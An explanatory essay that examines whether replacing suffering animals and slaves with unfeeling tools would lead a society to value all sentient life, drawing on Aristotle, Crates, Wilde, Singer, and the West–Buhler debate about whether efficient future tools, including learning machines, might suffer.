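# Would a society whose tools cannot suffer come to value all sentient life?

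## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some people argue that a society that can do its work with tools that feel nothing will stop exploiting beings that suffer, and will eventually come to value all sentient life. Others reply that such a society could stop using slaves and animals just because tools are more convenient, and care no more about them than before. Much of the dispute is about what changes when a tool takes over a job.

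A farmer who ploughs with two oxen might replace them with a tractor. The oxen worked under a yoke, and the farmer drove them on when they tired. Now no animal on the farm pulls anything, which is a large change for oxen, but the farmer's values may not have changed. He may have bought the tractor because it ploughs more acres in a day and needs no feed in winter, and he might go back to oxen next year if the price of fuel tripled.

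This farm is a case of *replacement*, in which a use of sentient beings ends because something else does the job better or more cheaply. *Inclusion* is a change of values, in which a society (or here one farmer) comes to give weight to a group of beings for their own sake. One rough way to tell them apart is to look at what the farmer does with the oxen afterwards. He has probably only replaced them if he sends them to the butcher the week the tractor arrives, but he probably cares about them if he keeps them at pasture and pays for hay that earns him nothing. Neither sign is conclusive, since a poor farmer may regret having to sell his oxen and a rich one may keep them because he likes how they look in a field. Inclusion can also happen without replacement, as when a farmer who has no prospect of getting a tractor stops work in the midday heat because his animals suffer in it.

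*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a definition of moral status from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things one may or may not do to it for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so anyone may crush it without considering its welfare. A farmer who feeds his ox only so that it can plough is doing much the same as a farmer who oils his tractor. A society's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests it counts for their own sake. A society that treats oxen only as this farmer does may never have included them in its moral circle.

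*Moral progress* means moral change for the better, which requires some standard of what is better, and philosophers disagree about how much the term covers. Federico Bina separates morally desirable change from progress in morality itself. If sparing oxen is good, the tractor brought desirable change, even if the farmer's morality did not improve. *Moral Teleology* (Hanno Sauer, 2023) adopts a wide notion that includes better social conditions as well as better values, so the tractor could qualify. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) distinguishes moral progress from improvements in states of affairs that are unrelated to agents. The tractor is hard to classify this way because an agent did buy it, but not to spare the oxen. Since philosophers disagree about the term, it is safer to ask separately whether the use of oxen ended and whether anyone's values changed.

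### Sentient life and sapient life

*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch used the word this way when speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and he credited Jeremy Bentham with bringing the idea to a wide audience. Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, regardless of whether they can talk. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the word more broadly, for the capacity for any felt experience. A being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be sentient in their sense but not in Birch's. The narrower sense is the useful one for a question about exploitation, because a being that minds nothing cannot suffer from its work.

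*Sapience* is the capacity for reasoning, self-awareness and planning. A being might have it with or without sentience. An ox, a mouse and a newborn child are sentient and, on the usual view, not sapient. Great apes are sentient and have at least some of the elements of sapience. According to *Leonardo*'s review of *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch thinks a being could have feelings without thought.

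Nobody has a clear living example of thought without feeling. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an artificial intellect that reasons like a person but has no experiences, and they add that whether this is possible depends on unsettled questions in metaphysics. Ali Ladak, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, also allows that future machines could have sophisticated cognition without good or bad experiences.

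So "all sentient life" and "all sapient life" cover different beings. A society that valued all sapient life would protect human adults, and perhaps apes and the unfeeling machine, but that value would give it no reason to spare the ox or the baby. "All sentient life" would include the ox, the baby and the ape, but not the machine.

A *non-suffering tool* is anything, however intelligent, that does a job without having experiences that feel bad, such as a tractor in place of an ox. An animal bred to enjoy hauling and to feel nothing unpleasant would qualify, even though it is sentient. The definition excludes any machine that feels pain, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare to a mouse, on which it is wrong to inflict pain without strong overriding reasons. Putting such a machine to hard work would raise the same moral problem as working an ox.

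### Three strengths of the claim

On the strict version, every society with such tools must come to value sentient life. The outcome is then *inevitable*, meaning that nearly every society that met the conditions would reach it sooner or later, the exceptions being societies destroyed first, for example by a plague. On the tendency version, most such societies will get there and some never will. On the enabling version, the tools only make wide concern easier, because people give up less by acting on it. If only the enabling version is true, the outcome may well be *contingent*, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen had history gone a little differently.

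Different evidence bears on each version. If a rich, mechanised society stayed indifferent to animals for ten thousand years, that would nearly refute the strict version. The tendency version could treat that society as an exception, and the enabling version would be barely affected. Fifty years of indifference would count for little against any of them. This protects the strict version but also weakens it, since a forecast with no deadline is very hard to refute. A good test of the enabling version would compare two societies that differ only in their tools, but history has no such pair. *Convergence*, in which different societies or thinkers reach the same moral views from different starting points, would support the strict and tendency versions, provided the societies had not simply learned from each other.

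Sauer defends something close to a tendency version of the claim for moral improvement in general. He thinks some mechanisms fairly reliably push societies to improve, but that no law guarantees this and societies need not all converge on a single end point. He also treats the widening of moral concern as one type of progress among many, often a by-product of other gains. His general optimism therefore gives only limited support to a forecast about concern for sentient beings in particular.

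### The widening circle from Lecky to Singer

The idea that concern spreads outward in rings is old. In the second century, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles described a person's duties as concentric circles, with the strongest duty at the centre. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky applied the idea to history. In *History of European Morals* (1869), he wrote that people's benevolence at first extends only to their family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally influences how they treat animals. Singer (1981) used the passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle*.

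Lecky was answering critics of his belief that human beings naturally perceive kindness to be better than cruelty. They objected that the best Romans had seen nothing wrong in gladiatorial shows. He replied that different ages share a tendency but should not be expected to share a standard. He even called it idle to ask whether slavery was "essentially" wrong, as opposed to wrong now. He also held that people's pursuits govern their morals more than their opinions do, which is closer to the argument about tools than his famous sentence about the circle is.

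Two years later Charles Darwin gave a similar account that included causes. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), as small tribes unite into larger communities, each person can see by "the simplest reason" that he ought to extend sympathy to members of his nation whom he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier keeps his sympathies from reaching all nations and races. Sympathy for animals is "one of the latest moral acquisitions". Darwin thought that it arises incidentally as sympathy grows more tender and extends more widely. He thought that once a few people honour and practise it, it spreads to the young through instruction and example, and eventually through public opinion. In the second edition he called slavery a great crime and wrote that even the most civilised nations had not regarded it as one until quite recently, especially because the slaves generally belonged to a different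 race from their masters.

Darwin gives little evidence for the sequence. He cites Roman gladiatorial shows, the gauchos of the Pampas (most of whom, he says, found the idea of humanity to animals new) and his generally low opinion of the peoples he calls savages. The sequence ranks people like Darwin near the top. It also fits badly with the Indian traditions of *ahimsa*, or non-harm, which gave animals moral standing long before Victorian England did.

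Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who did most to revive the idea, added an argument about where the circle should stop widening. He says it has grown from family and tribe to nation and race, and that people are beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. He credits much of this to reasoning, which he thinks leads people further than they meant to go. Plato, for example, widened the circle by arguing that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks, though he still allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. Singer thinks the "only justifiable stopping place" is a circle that includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. That includes most animals, though it is uncertain whether it includes animals such as oysters.

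Singer's "justifiable" stopping place is a conclusion about what people ought to do, not a description of what they have done. In 1981 he described the extension to animals as only just getting under way, and he was not sure it would be the last. He discusses Albert Schweitzer, whose "reverence for life" included plants, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who expected ethics to keep widening beyond sentient life. A society that followed them would value much more than the claim requires.

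### Two meanings of "evolutionary step"

Calling concern for all sentient beings an evolutionary step can mean that it is a stage all societies pass through. The philosopher Rafael Ruiz de Lira writes in *Moral Progress* (2024) that Kant, Hegel, Marx and Comte saw history this way. They proposed deterministic models with "iron laws" of historical improvement, in which God, economics or technology drove social advance.

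It can also mean that selection favours wide concern, so that groups with it outlast or outbreed groups without it. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, Darwin makes this argument for sympathy, reasoning that communities with the greatest number of the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. The argument works well for sympathy among creatures that, in his words, "aid and defend one another", but much less well for sympathy towards an ox too old to work, since feeding it does nothing obvious for the farmer's children. Darwin wrote that sympathy reaches animals "incidentally", which suggests that concern for them is a side effect of a selected trait.

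Selection can also act on customs. Sauer, for example, holds that the filters through which one generation passes its norms to the next are not morally neutral. But neither kind of selection makes a trait a stage that every society must reach. A trait can spread in some groups and never arise in others, and it can fade when the conditions that favoured it disappear. Evidence that kindness was once advantageous therefore doesn't show that every society will become kind, or that a kind society will extend its kindness to animals such as oxen.

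### How wide the circle is and how much its members count

If the farmer does come to count the ox for its own sake, he may still give its interests a little weight or a lot. Two societies may therefore include the same beings and treat them very differently. In a summary of his paper *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, reposted by Vasco Grilo (2026), Ruiz de Lira calls the range of beings included "width" and the weight they receive "depth". Singer's view is a "moral cylinder", in which similar interests get equal weight whoever has them, so a mouse's pain counts as much as a similar human pain. (Singer does not conclude that the mouse's life is worth as much as the human's, since humans have interests that mice lack.) The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchical view, which Ruiz de Lira draws as a "moral cone". Everyone may be inside the cone, but their weight shrinks with distance from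 the centre. Weight can also fall below zero, as when people treat the destruction of a plague of insects as good in itself.

Much past moral change was in how much weight people's interests received. Ruiz de Lira points out that women rarely lacked moral standing entirely, as a rock does; they were inside the moral circle but counted for less. He adds that widening the circle is not always an improvement, because people can extend concern to things that have no welfare.

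Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* lists three reasons why someone might give an animal less weight than a person. They might think the animal is capable of less welfare, think the same amount of welfare matters less when it is the animal's, or doubt that the animal has moral standing. Concern can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, a person might care about every animal alive today but hardly at all about beings in the future.

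A little arithmetic shows why weight matters so much here. Let *h* be the harm that a practice does to animals and *b* the advantage that people get from it over the best alternative, on the same scale. Let *w* be the weight that the society gives to an animal's harm compared with a similar human harm. A society that acts on its values will drop the practice when

*w* × *h* > *b*.

Suppose *h* is 100 and *b* is 10. A society that gives the animals equal weight (*w* = 1) stops the practice, since 100 is more than 10. A society with *w* = 0.05 continues, since 5 is less than 10, even though the animals are inside its moral circle. If a decent substitute then lowers *b* to 1, the second society stops too, although its values have not changed. If the substitute is better than what it replaces, *b* is negative, and even a society with *w* = 0 gives up the practice.

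So the end of a practice is weak evidence of how much a society cares, and it is no evidence once the tool is better and cheaper than the animal. The same calculation is the strongest argument for the enabling version of the claim, because it shows how a tool could let a society act on a small concern that previously had no effect. It also shows that "value all sentient life" is ambiguous. A society that gave every sentient being a weight of one in a million would fit the phrase, even though few of those beings would be better off.

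### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. People exploit sentient beings mainly because those beings are useful.
2. Tools that cannot suffer will do the work better.
3. People come to condemn what they no longer need.
4. That concern spreads to all sentient beings and lasts.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish only replacement, meaning that machines take over the oxen's work. Premise 3 adds inclusion, which requires a farmer who owns a tractor to think it wrong that his neighbour still works oxen, where before he would have thought it normal. Premise 4 requires this concern to extend to hens, fish and the mice in the grain store, including animals that no machine ever replaced, and to last through a year when fuel triples in price.

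Four premises that are each usually true may not be enough to establish the tendency version. If each held in 80% of the societies where the earlier ones held, all four would hold in about 41% of societies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is short of "most". The rate would have to be a little over 84% for all four to hold in more than half. The enabling version is much weaker. It requires only that wide and lasting concern be more common in societies that have the tools than it would have been without them.

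## The argument that convenience will end the use of suffering beings

The idea that better tools would make slaves unnecessary goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics* (about 350 BCE). Aristotle divides a household's instruments into living and lifeless ones. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, and a slave is a living instrument too. He also calls the ox "the poor man's slave". If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he writes, "chief workmen would not want [need] servants, nor masters slaves".

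Aristotle was explaining why masters need slaves when weaving shuttles don't move on their own, not making a forecast. His models for such tools come from myth: the statues of Daedalus, and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which walked into the gods' assembly by themselves.

Aristotle also defended slavery on grounds that did not depend on need. He thought some people are slaves by nature, and that for them slavery is "both expedient and right". A master who agreed could have owned a loom that worked itself, needed no slaves, and still seen nothing wrong with a neighbour who kept them. Aristotle also reports that some people already thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, and they had reached that view without such a loom. So even in the oldest version of the argument, needing slaves and approving of slavery are separate matters.

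### Self-moving pots and a plea from the beasts

Roughly a century before the *Politics*, the Athenian comic poet Crates staged the same idea in *The Beasts*. Only fragments survive, which Konstantakos (2019) gives in Greek and English in *The Beginnings of the Märchenkomödie in Classical Athens* (a *Märchenkomödie* is a fairy-tale comedy). In one, a character asks whether nobody will own slaves any more, so that an old man will have to do all his own work. The other speaker says no, because he will make everything move by itself. The table will lay itself, the ladle will pour the wine and the cup will wash itself. When the diner calls for the fish, it answers that it is not yet roasted on the other side, and he tells it to turn over and salt itself.

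In another fragment someone, evidently one of the beasts, tells people that they may boil cabbages and roast fish but must keep their hands "away from us". The other speaker is dismayed and asks if this means no more meat from the market and no more sausages. According to *Δήμοι (fr. 144)*, part of a commentary on the comic poet Eupolis, Crates' title can mean "Animals" as easily as "Wild Animals". The broader meaning suits this exchange, since sausages are usually made from domestic animals.

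The same play therefore had both a household without slaves and a demand that people give up meat. No surviving line connects the two by arguing, for example, that people can spare the animals now that the pots cook by themselves. Athenaeus quotes the two passages for unrelated reasons in *The Deipnosophists or Banquet Of The Learned Of Athenaeus*, a huge collection of quotations compiled around 200 CE. He quotes the passage about the self-laying table in a discussion of slaves. In an earlier book of the same work, he quotes the start of the plea for the beasts because it contains the word for salted fish, whose grammatical gender the diners are debating. Crates may have joined the two ideas in the lost parts of the play, or they may have belonged to rival schemes. The beasts are also pleading for themselves, which is different from people having a change of heart, and fish are still food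 in both passages.

Other Athenian comedies imagined effortless plenty with much more meat. In the plays that Athenaeus quotes alongside Crates, rivers of soup roll lumps of beef past the couches, and roast thrushes fly into people's mouths, in one case begging to be swallowed. After one such passage, Athenaeus's speaker wonders why anyone would need servants, which is nearly Aristotle's point. These are jokes, and *The Idler's Paradise in Attic Comedy* (2009) describes this one string of quotations as the main evidence for the theme. Still, the poets could evidently picture the end of slave labour easily without imagining any new concern for animals.

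### Wilde's mechanical slaves

Oscar Wilde turned Aristotle's remark into a proposal in his 1891 essay on socialism, later published as the book *The Soul of Man* (1900). In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, he writes that "civilisation requires slaves" and that the Greeks were right, since culture is almost impossible unless somebody does the ugly and boring work. But he calls human slavery "wrong, insecure, and demoralising", so he wants machines to do the work instead.

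Unlike Aristotle, Wilde condemned slavery, and he did not think machines had taught people to condemn it. He credited the end of American slavery to abolitionist agitators "in Boston and elsewhere", who owned no slaves and had no stake in the matter. In his version, people first make the moral judgement and machines then make it practical to act on that judgement, which is close to the enabling version of the claim.

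Wilde also saw that a machine does not necessarily help those it replaces. In another extract on For Work / Against Work, one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, and the five hundred lose their jobs, go hungry and start stealing. Wilde blamed private property for this and expected socialism to cure it. The farmer's oxen are in a similar position when a tractor replaces them, because the convenience goes to the farmer, who may or may not use any of it for their benefit.

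### West's argument from laziness

Ben West set out the modern form of the argument in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He had heard it in 2014 from someone who preferred to stay anonymous, and it changed his mind.

Before that lunch, West had expected the future to be bad, mainly because of factory farming. Americans kill about ten billion farmed land animals for food each year, roughly thirty for every person in the country. Technology seemed to have made things worse. Vitamin D supplements let farmers keep chickens indoors all the time, and antibiotics let them pack the birds so tightly that each had a space about two-thirds the size of a sheet of paper. If that trend continued, new technology would increase the suffering.

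The reply was that nobody involved had wanted the chickens to suffer. People wanted cheap, tasty food, and the easiest way of getting it happened to be cruel. Everything then depends on whether the easy way will still be the cruel way in future. West's steps are, in slightly compressed form:

1. People are generally lazy and not evil.
2. So suffering will exist in future only where it lets people be lazier.
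3. The most efficient ways of solving problems do not seem to involve suffering.
4. So as technology improves, people will move towards methods without suffering.
5. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. As technology improves, the effort required will shrink.
7. So the future will contain less suffering, and will therefore be good.

"Lazy" covers saving money as well as effort. West's examples include the trucks that replaced horses and mules, robots without consciousness that might one day plough fields and pick cocoa, and meat grown without a conscious animal. As examples of the small effort in step 5, he cites vegans, shoppers who pay more for animal products they believe are less cruel, and people who seek out chocolate made without slave labour. He knows of no large group that makes an effort to buy crueller products.

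### Efficiency and cheaper kindness

Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, points out that West made two arguments. The efficiency argument (steps 1 to 4) says that the most efficient methods will win out and will happen not to hurt anyone. The kindness argument (steps 5 and 6) says that people care a little about suffering beings and that acting on this concern will require less sacrifice over time. Buhler rejects the efficiency argument, arguing that slaves and oxen were inefficient for reasons other than their suffering. He tentatively accepts the kindness argument, though he thinks it is weak by itself.

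The efficiency argument requires only that people dislike waste, so it would work even in a society that did not care about animals at all. The kindness argument could work even if the cruel method always stayed slightly cheaper, but it fails in a society where everyone is completely indifferent to animals.

Wilde might have distrusted the kindness argument. He thought the worst slave-owners were the kind ones, because they kept the slaves and everyone else from seeing how horrible the system was. Something similar could happen when kinder products get cheaper. A shopper who might have given up eggs if all hens were kept in the worst sheds may instead pay a little extra for eggs from a roomier shed and feel that the matter is settled. West's conclusion still holds in part, because each hen suffers less in a roomier shed, but people go on using hens.

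West said that the argument was not a proof. He imagined the campaign against genetically modified food turning into a campaign against meat grown without animals, with people rejecting the painless method for reasons unrelated to pain. He also did not think he had refuted worries about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The most important caveat concerns step 3. A commenter on the post imagined someone in the future filling a historical game with conscious characters because that is the easiest way to make it realistic. West agreed that the more things suffering is useful for, the less reasonable his third step becomes. About six years later, in a comment that Buhler quotes, he wrote that this was the point on which he had most changed his mind. He suggested that the most efficient paperclip maximiser (an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips)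 might be one that is "really sad about the lack of paperclips".

West's chickens raise a further difficulty, about time. People moved the hen into a cage out of the same laziness that led them to replace the mule with a truck. Before a machine replaces an animal, engineers may spend a long time finding ways to make the animal cheaper to use, usually in ways that harm it. West's steps put no limit on how long that period lasts or how many animals live through it.

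### Whether people ever want the suffering itself

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because even if people are *generally* not evil, some may be, and they would cause suffering for reasons other than laziness. How much this matters depends on how often people want the suffering itself, or want something they cannot get without it. One way to find out is to see what people do when offered a substitute that feels nothing.

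Blood sports give mixed results. Shooters used to fire at live pigeons released from traps, and nearly all of them now fire at clay discs. Greyhound tracks use a mechanical hare. In both sports most people evidently wanted the shot or the race, and the animal's pain was a by-product, as West would expect. Fox hunters also had a substitute, because hounds will follow a scent dragged across the fields. Some English packs hunted this way from the nineteenth century, but most kept to foxes until a ban took effect in 2005. Few hunters would have said that they enjoyed the fox's terror, but they wanted a real chase after a wild animal, and such a chase presumably terrifies the fox.

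Public torture fits West's picture badly. In 1757 a large crowd in Paris watched executioners burn Robert-François Damiens with pincers and pull him apart with horses because he had stabbed Louis XV. The authorities could say that the pain was a means of deterring others. But French courts also sometimes hanged effigies, which could not suffer. An effigy was cheap and made a spectacle, yet the courts used one only when they could not get hold of the condemned person.

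Punishment in general has this feature. Someone who wants prisons only to keep dangerous people off the streets should welcome a painless device that does the same job, but someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer won't want it, because it removes the suffering. Athenaeus relates that Mithridates captured the people of Chios and handed them over in chains to their own slaves, to be taken to Colchis. Athenaeus saw this as divine anger at the Chians for having been the first to use bought slaves. Mithridates could have shipped them without involving the slaves, but that would have left out the humiliation.

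The wish to dominate is harder to measure. Aristotle thought it better to rule over men than over wild beasts, since better subjects do better work, and a master who took pride in that would get little from ruling a loom. But he also says that masters who can afford it leave their slaves to a steward and take up philosophy or politics, which suggests that many of them found giving orders a chore. Imitations may also satisfy much of the appetite for power. Millions of people spend their evenings killing video game characters that feel nothing. But imitations would not satisfy a tyrant who wants people to really fear him.

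The premise that cruelty is mostly a by-product looks true if one counts victims. The world's bullrings kill very few animals compared with the ten billion that Americans eat each year, and hardly anyone who eats chicken wants the chicken to have had a bad life. But the premise does not hold for all cruelty. West's evidence about shoppers comes from groceries, where nobody pays extra for cruelty, but people do buy tickets to bullfights. More efficient tools will not end such practices, because the customers are not looking for efficiency. Technology could also make cruelty easier for the few who want it. In the past a sadist needed access to victims, who were expensive to keep and might fight back.

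### An example with prices

Some invented numbers show how convenience could empty the farms of working animals without altering anyone's values. Suppose that a hundred people each buy one sack of flour a month. A miller can grind it with a mule or with an engine, and the flour is the same. Let *p* be the extra price of the engine-ground flour, and let *v* be the most that a particular buyer will pay to spare the mule. The buyer chooses the engine when

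*p* ≤ *v*.

Fifty of the buyers care nothing about mules, so their *v* is 0. Thirty would pay 1 extra, fifteen would pay 3, and five would pay 5. These values stay fixed, and only the prices change.

| Price with the mule | Price with the engine | Extra price *p* | Buyers who choose the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | −1 | 100 |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

When the engine is new and costs 4 more than the mule, only the five buyers keenest to spare the mule pay for it. As the difference falls to 1, forty-five more switch because sparing the mule has become cheaper, though each still pays something to do so. When the engine becomes cheaper than the mule, the fifty indifferent buyers switch too, just to save money. The miller sells his mules, and a visitor to the town might conclude that its people had come to object to using working animals.

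Then someone breeds a mule that eats half as much, and the price of mule-ground flour drops to 7. Engine-ground flour now costs 2 more, so the fifty buyers who never cared about the mule and the thirty who would pay at most 1 extra to spare it go back to mule-ground flour. The other twenty stay with the engine. On average, the hundred buyers would pay 1 extra to spare the mule, just as they would have in the month when nobody used one.

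At any extra price, the share of people who choose the engine is the share whose *v* is at least that high. When the engine is cheaper by 1, people in this town make the same choices as people in a town where everyone would pay 5 extra for the engine. The towns' choices differ only when the price of mule-ground flour falls to 7, because some people here then stop choosing the engine while everyone in the other town stays with it.

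A buyer who enjoyed the thought of a suffering mule would have a negative *v*. If his were −3, he would still buy mule-ground flour when the engine was cheaper by 1, and would switch only once the engine saved him 3 or more. Bullfights and fox hunts fit into the example in this way, since a small saving will not persuade some people to switch.

Returning to the mule may also be harder than it looks in the table. By then the miller may have pulled down the stable, and nobody in town may remember how to harness a mule. If changing back added more than 2 to the price of each sack of mule-ground flour, all hundred buyers would keep buying engine-ground flour. Replacement can therefore last a long time for reasons unrelated to concern for mules, and a century without a practice does not prove that anyone disapproves of it.

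### Less use of animals without more concern for them

If its steps hold, West's argument supports a forecast that people will use suffering beings less. It gives no reason to expect that people will come to value those beings, since neither half of it involves a change of values. West did not claim that they would, since his conclusion was about how much suffering the future will contain. To conclude that society would come to value all sentient life, one would also need a reason why the fifty indifferent buyers would start to care.

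Animal suffering could increase even if painless methods take over most of the work that animals now do, because the total amount of work may also grow. If painless methods did 90% of that work but the total grew twentyfold, animals would do the remaining tenth, which is twice what they do today. West's own figures for chickens come from a century in which the total grew very fast.

The final step, from less suffering to a good future, also has a gap. Replacing a sentient being with a tool removes the being's enjoyment as well as its suffering. This is probably a good trade for a caged hen, but it might not be for an ox with a considerate owner and a decent pasture. A society that valued sentient life for its own sake would want to distinguish these cases, but a buyer comparing prices has no reason to.

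Many sentient beings also do no work that a tool could take over. The farmer never used the mice in his grain store, so no invention can replace them. He wants them gone, and the convenient method is poison, which commonly kills a mouse by internal bleeding over several days. He would switch to a painless method only if it were cheaper or if he cared enough to pay the difference.

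## Whether the most efficient tools will be ones that cannot suffer

West based his third step, that the most efficient methods do not seem to involve suffering, largely on history. For example, trucks replaced mules, which had suffered. Buhler thinks machines outperformed slaves and oxen because living bodies are weak, get tired and need food, not because they suffer. He calls it "a lucky coincidence" that suffering and inefficiency have gone together so far.

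In a comment on Buhler's post, Vasco Grilo argued that suffering does limit how useful an animal is. Past a certain point, worse conditions on a factory farm kill or cripple so many animals that the farmer loses more than he saves. Buhler asked him to imagine farmed animals with the same needs but no feelings. The farmer would still have to keep them in decent enough conditions to make a profit. Grilo agreed with Buhler that the limit therefore comes from the animals' needs.

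The same test applies to the ox. An ox that felt nothing would still eat all winter and pull less than a tractor, so the farmer would replace it just as quickly.

| | Living body that needs food or rest | Machine that needs only power |
|---|---|---|
| **Has feelings** | Ox, human slave | A future machine that suffers |
| **Has no feelings** | Madder plant | Tractor |

The history of slaves and oxen lets us compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, but those two differ in both respects, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. The madder plant is a useful test because almost nobody thinks it suffers. European dyers got red dye from its roots for centuries, and farmers had to wait about three years for a good crop. In 1869 chemists worked out how to make the same dye from coal tar, and madder farming collapsed within a couple of decades. Factory-made dye replaced madder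 because the plant grew slowly and took up land, which supports Buhler's explanation of the past.

Slaves ran away and worked slowly partly because they hated their condition, and owners paid overseers and patrols to stop them. A worker who didn't mind anything would have been cheaper to control, so it is a little too strong to say that suffering was "never the limiting factor".

The unfeeling animal also causes trouble for Buhler's warning that suffering may turn out to be useful in the future. If a being without feelings could do everything that a suffering one does, suffering itself would make a being neither less efficient nor more so. The practical question is then whether a designer can get the useful behaviour without the feeling. The examples of the ox and the tractor don't settle this, because the question concerns the top right of the table, which is empty as far as anyone knows.

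### A sorting algorithm that suffers

West replied in the comments under Buhler's post, agreeing that everything depended on whether future kinds of suffering would also be inefficient. As a reason to think they would be, he offered quicksort, a standard algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly dividing it into smaller and larger items. West was fairly confident that quicksort involves no suffering. He would expect an algorithm that suffered while sorting to be slower, presumably because producing the suffering would take extra computing steps.

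West overstated the case when he called quicksort provably the most efficient way to sort a list. Any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons, and quicksort is one of several methods that match this on average. The error doesn't undermine his argument, but it shows why sorting is a favourable example. Mathematicians know roughly the least work that sorting requires, so they can see that there is little room for anything superfluous, whereas nobody knows the least work required to run a farm or raise a child. West said he didn't know whether the pattern would hold for more complex algorithms, only that he would be surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it would not.

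Buhler accepted that the pattern might hold generally, but thought that even then it would show only that suffering is an inefficient way to *motivate* an algorithm. Someone might still want suffering for another reason, such as a scientific experiment whose results are meaningful only if the subject is sentient.

West found some such examples plausible. But he said the future would be bad overall only if most computation involved suffering, and a few examples could not show that. Buhler answered that he had claimed only that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to favour painless methods by default, not that the future would be bad overall.

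West and Buhler could both be right. Suffering might be useful in only a few jobs, as West suspects, even if we can't learn from the history of mules which jobs those are. But they disagree about what to expect without evidence. West thinks a mind that suffers probably has something superfluous, and Buhler thinks the question is open. If Buhler is right, premise 2 (that tools that cannot suffer will do the work better) loses its main support, though it may still be true.

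The larger claim could be true even if premise 2 is false, because it is only about societies whose tools cannot suffer. If the most efficient tools can suffer, fewer societies will meet that condition, but those that do might still come to value all sentient life.

### Pain as a signal

The best evidence that suffering is useful is that animals have it. People born unable to feel pain burn themselves and break bones without noticing, and many die young. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to find a less unpleasant substitute for pain for his leprosy patients, who had lost the feeling in their hands and kept injuring them. His team made gloves with pressure sensors that gave a warning signal. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, Brand says the patients ignored the warnings. When the team tried electric shocks instead, patients switched the device off whenever it interfered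 with something they wanted to do.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's explanation of suffering fits this failure. Metzinger (2015) argues in *What If They Need To Suffer?* that human thinking is so efficient because people suffer so much. On his account, a suffering being experiences a bad state as its own and cannot detach itself from it, whereas Brand's patients could detach themselves with a switch.

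Pain is hard to replace with a painless warning in human beings, because their many other desires compete with the warning. Engineers have more freedom when they design a machine, because they can give the warning control over what the machine does. Many modern cars, for example, cut the engine's power when it overheats, whatever the driver wants, and presumably feel no pain.

Learning may be a harder case than protection from damage. Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of large-scale future suffering, suggests that because evolution uses pain, machines too might learn more efficiently from both negative and positive signals. In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), he adds that sufficiently complex learners of this kind might be able to suffer. He is referring to reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number (its reward) after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to get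 a higher total. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, points out that this closely parallels how brains learn from reward and punishment, and concludes that even the simple programs of that time had a very small but nonzero moral importance.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some reason for doubting that the negative numbers are essential. Suppose that a program runs indefinitely and counts a reward that is *t* steps away at γ*ᵗ* of its face value, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the designer adds a constant *c* to every reward, the value of every possible way of behaving rises by the same amount:

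*c* + *c*γ + *c*γ² + … = *c* / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, the rise is 10. A way of behaving that was worth −2 is now worth 8, and one that was worth −5 is now worth 5. The first is still better by 3. A designer can therefore turn penalties into smaller rewards without changing which behaviour is best, though the program may learn it faster or slower.

Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative does not work for every task. A robot that loses a point for each second it spends in a maze should hurry out, but if it gains a point for each second, it should stay in. Whether a reward is negative may also have nothing to do with suffering. If a program suffers when things go worse than it expected, adding a constant will not help, because its expectations will rise by the same amount.

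West's example of a sad paperclip maximiser only works if suffering can motivate a machine. Buhler did not find it very convincing, and the arithmetic gives his doubts some support, because sadness would have to do something for the machine that a low number could not. Sadness might do so in a mind as complicated as a person's. When West was asked about learning in 2017, he said he would be surprised if it required suffering.

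### Suffering as a by-product of complex minds

A tool might also suffer because the abilities that make it useful come with feelings. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik suggests that consciousness is useful for planning, manipulating mental images and modelling oneself. If so, intelligent beings on different planets may well tend to be conscious. He admits that he may just be failing to imagine intelligence without consciousness.

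One commenter on West's post worried that the easiest way to build a machine as clever as a person might be to copy a human brain into software. The commenter thought such a copy would be conscious by default, though its designers could presumably edit the suffering out. Since 2017, AI systems have learned to do skilled work without anyone copying a brain, so this shortcut now looks less likely to come first. It still shows how laziness could lead to suffering, because copying a working mind requires much less understanding than designing one that works and feels nothing.

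Part of a tool might also suffer even if the tool as a whole does not. Tomasik calls such parts *suffering subroutines*. A subroutine is a piece of a program that does one task, and he worries that some may be similar enough to the brain's pain systems to suffer themselves. If they were useful, an advanced civilisation might run them in enormous numbers, because "profit and power may take precedence over pity". In *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, on his website Reducing Suffering, he uses the example of the people of China imitating a brain by telephone, each acting as a few cells. The imaginary brain might be happy and relaxed while the people making the calls were exhausted and miserable.

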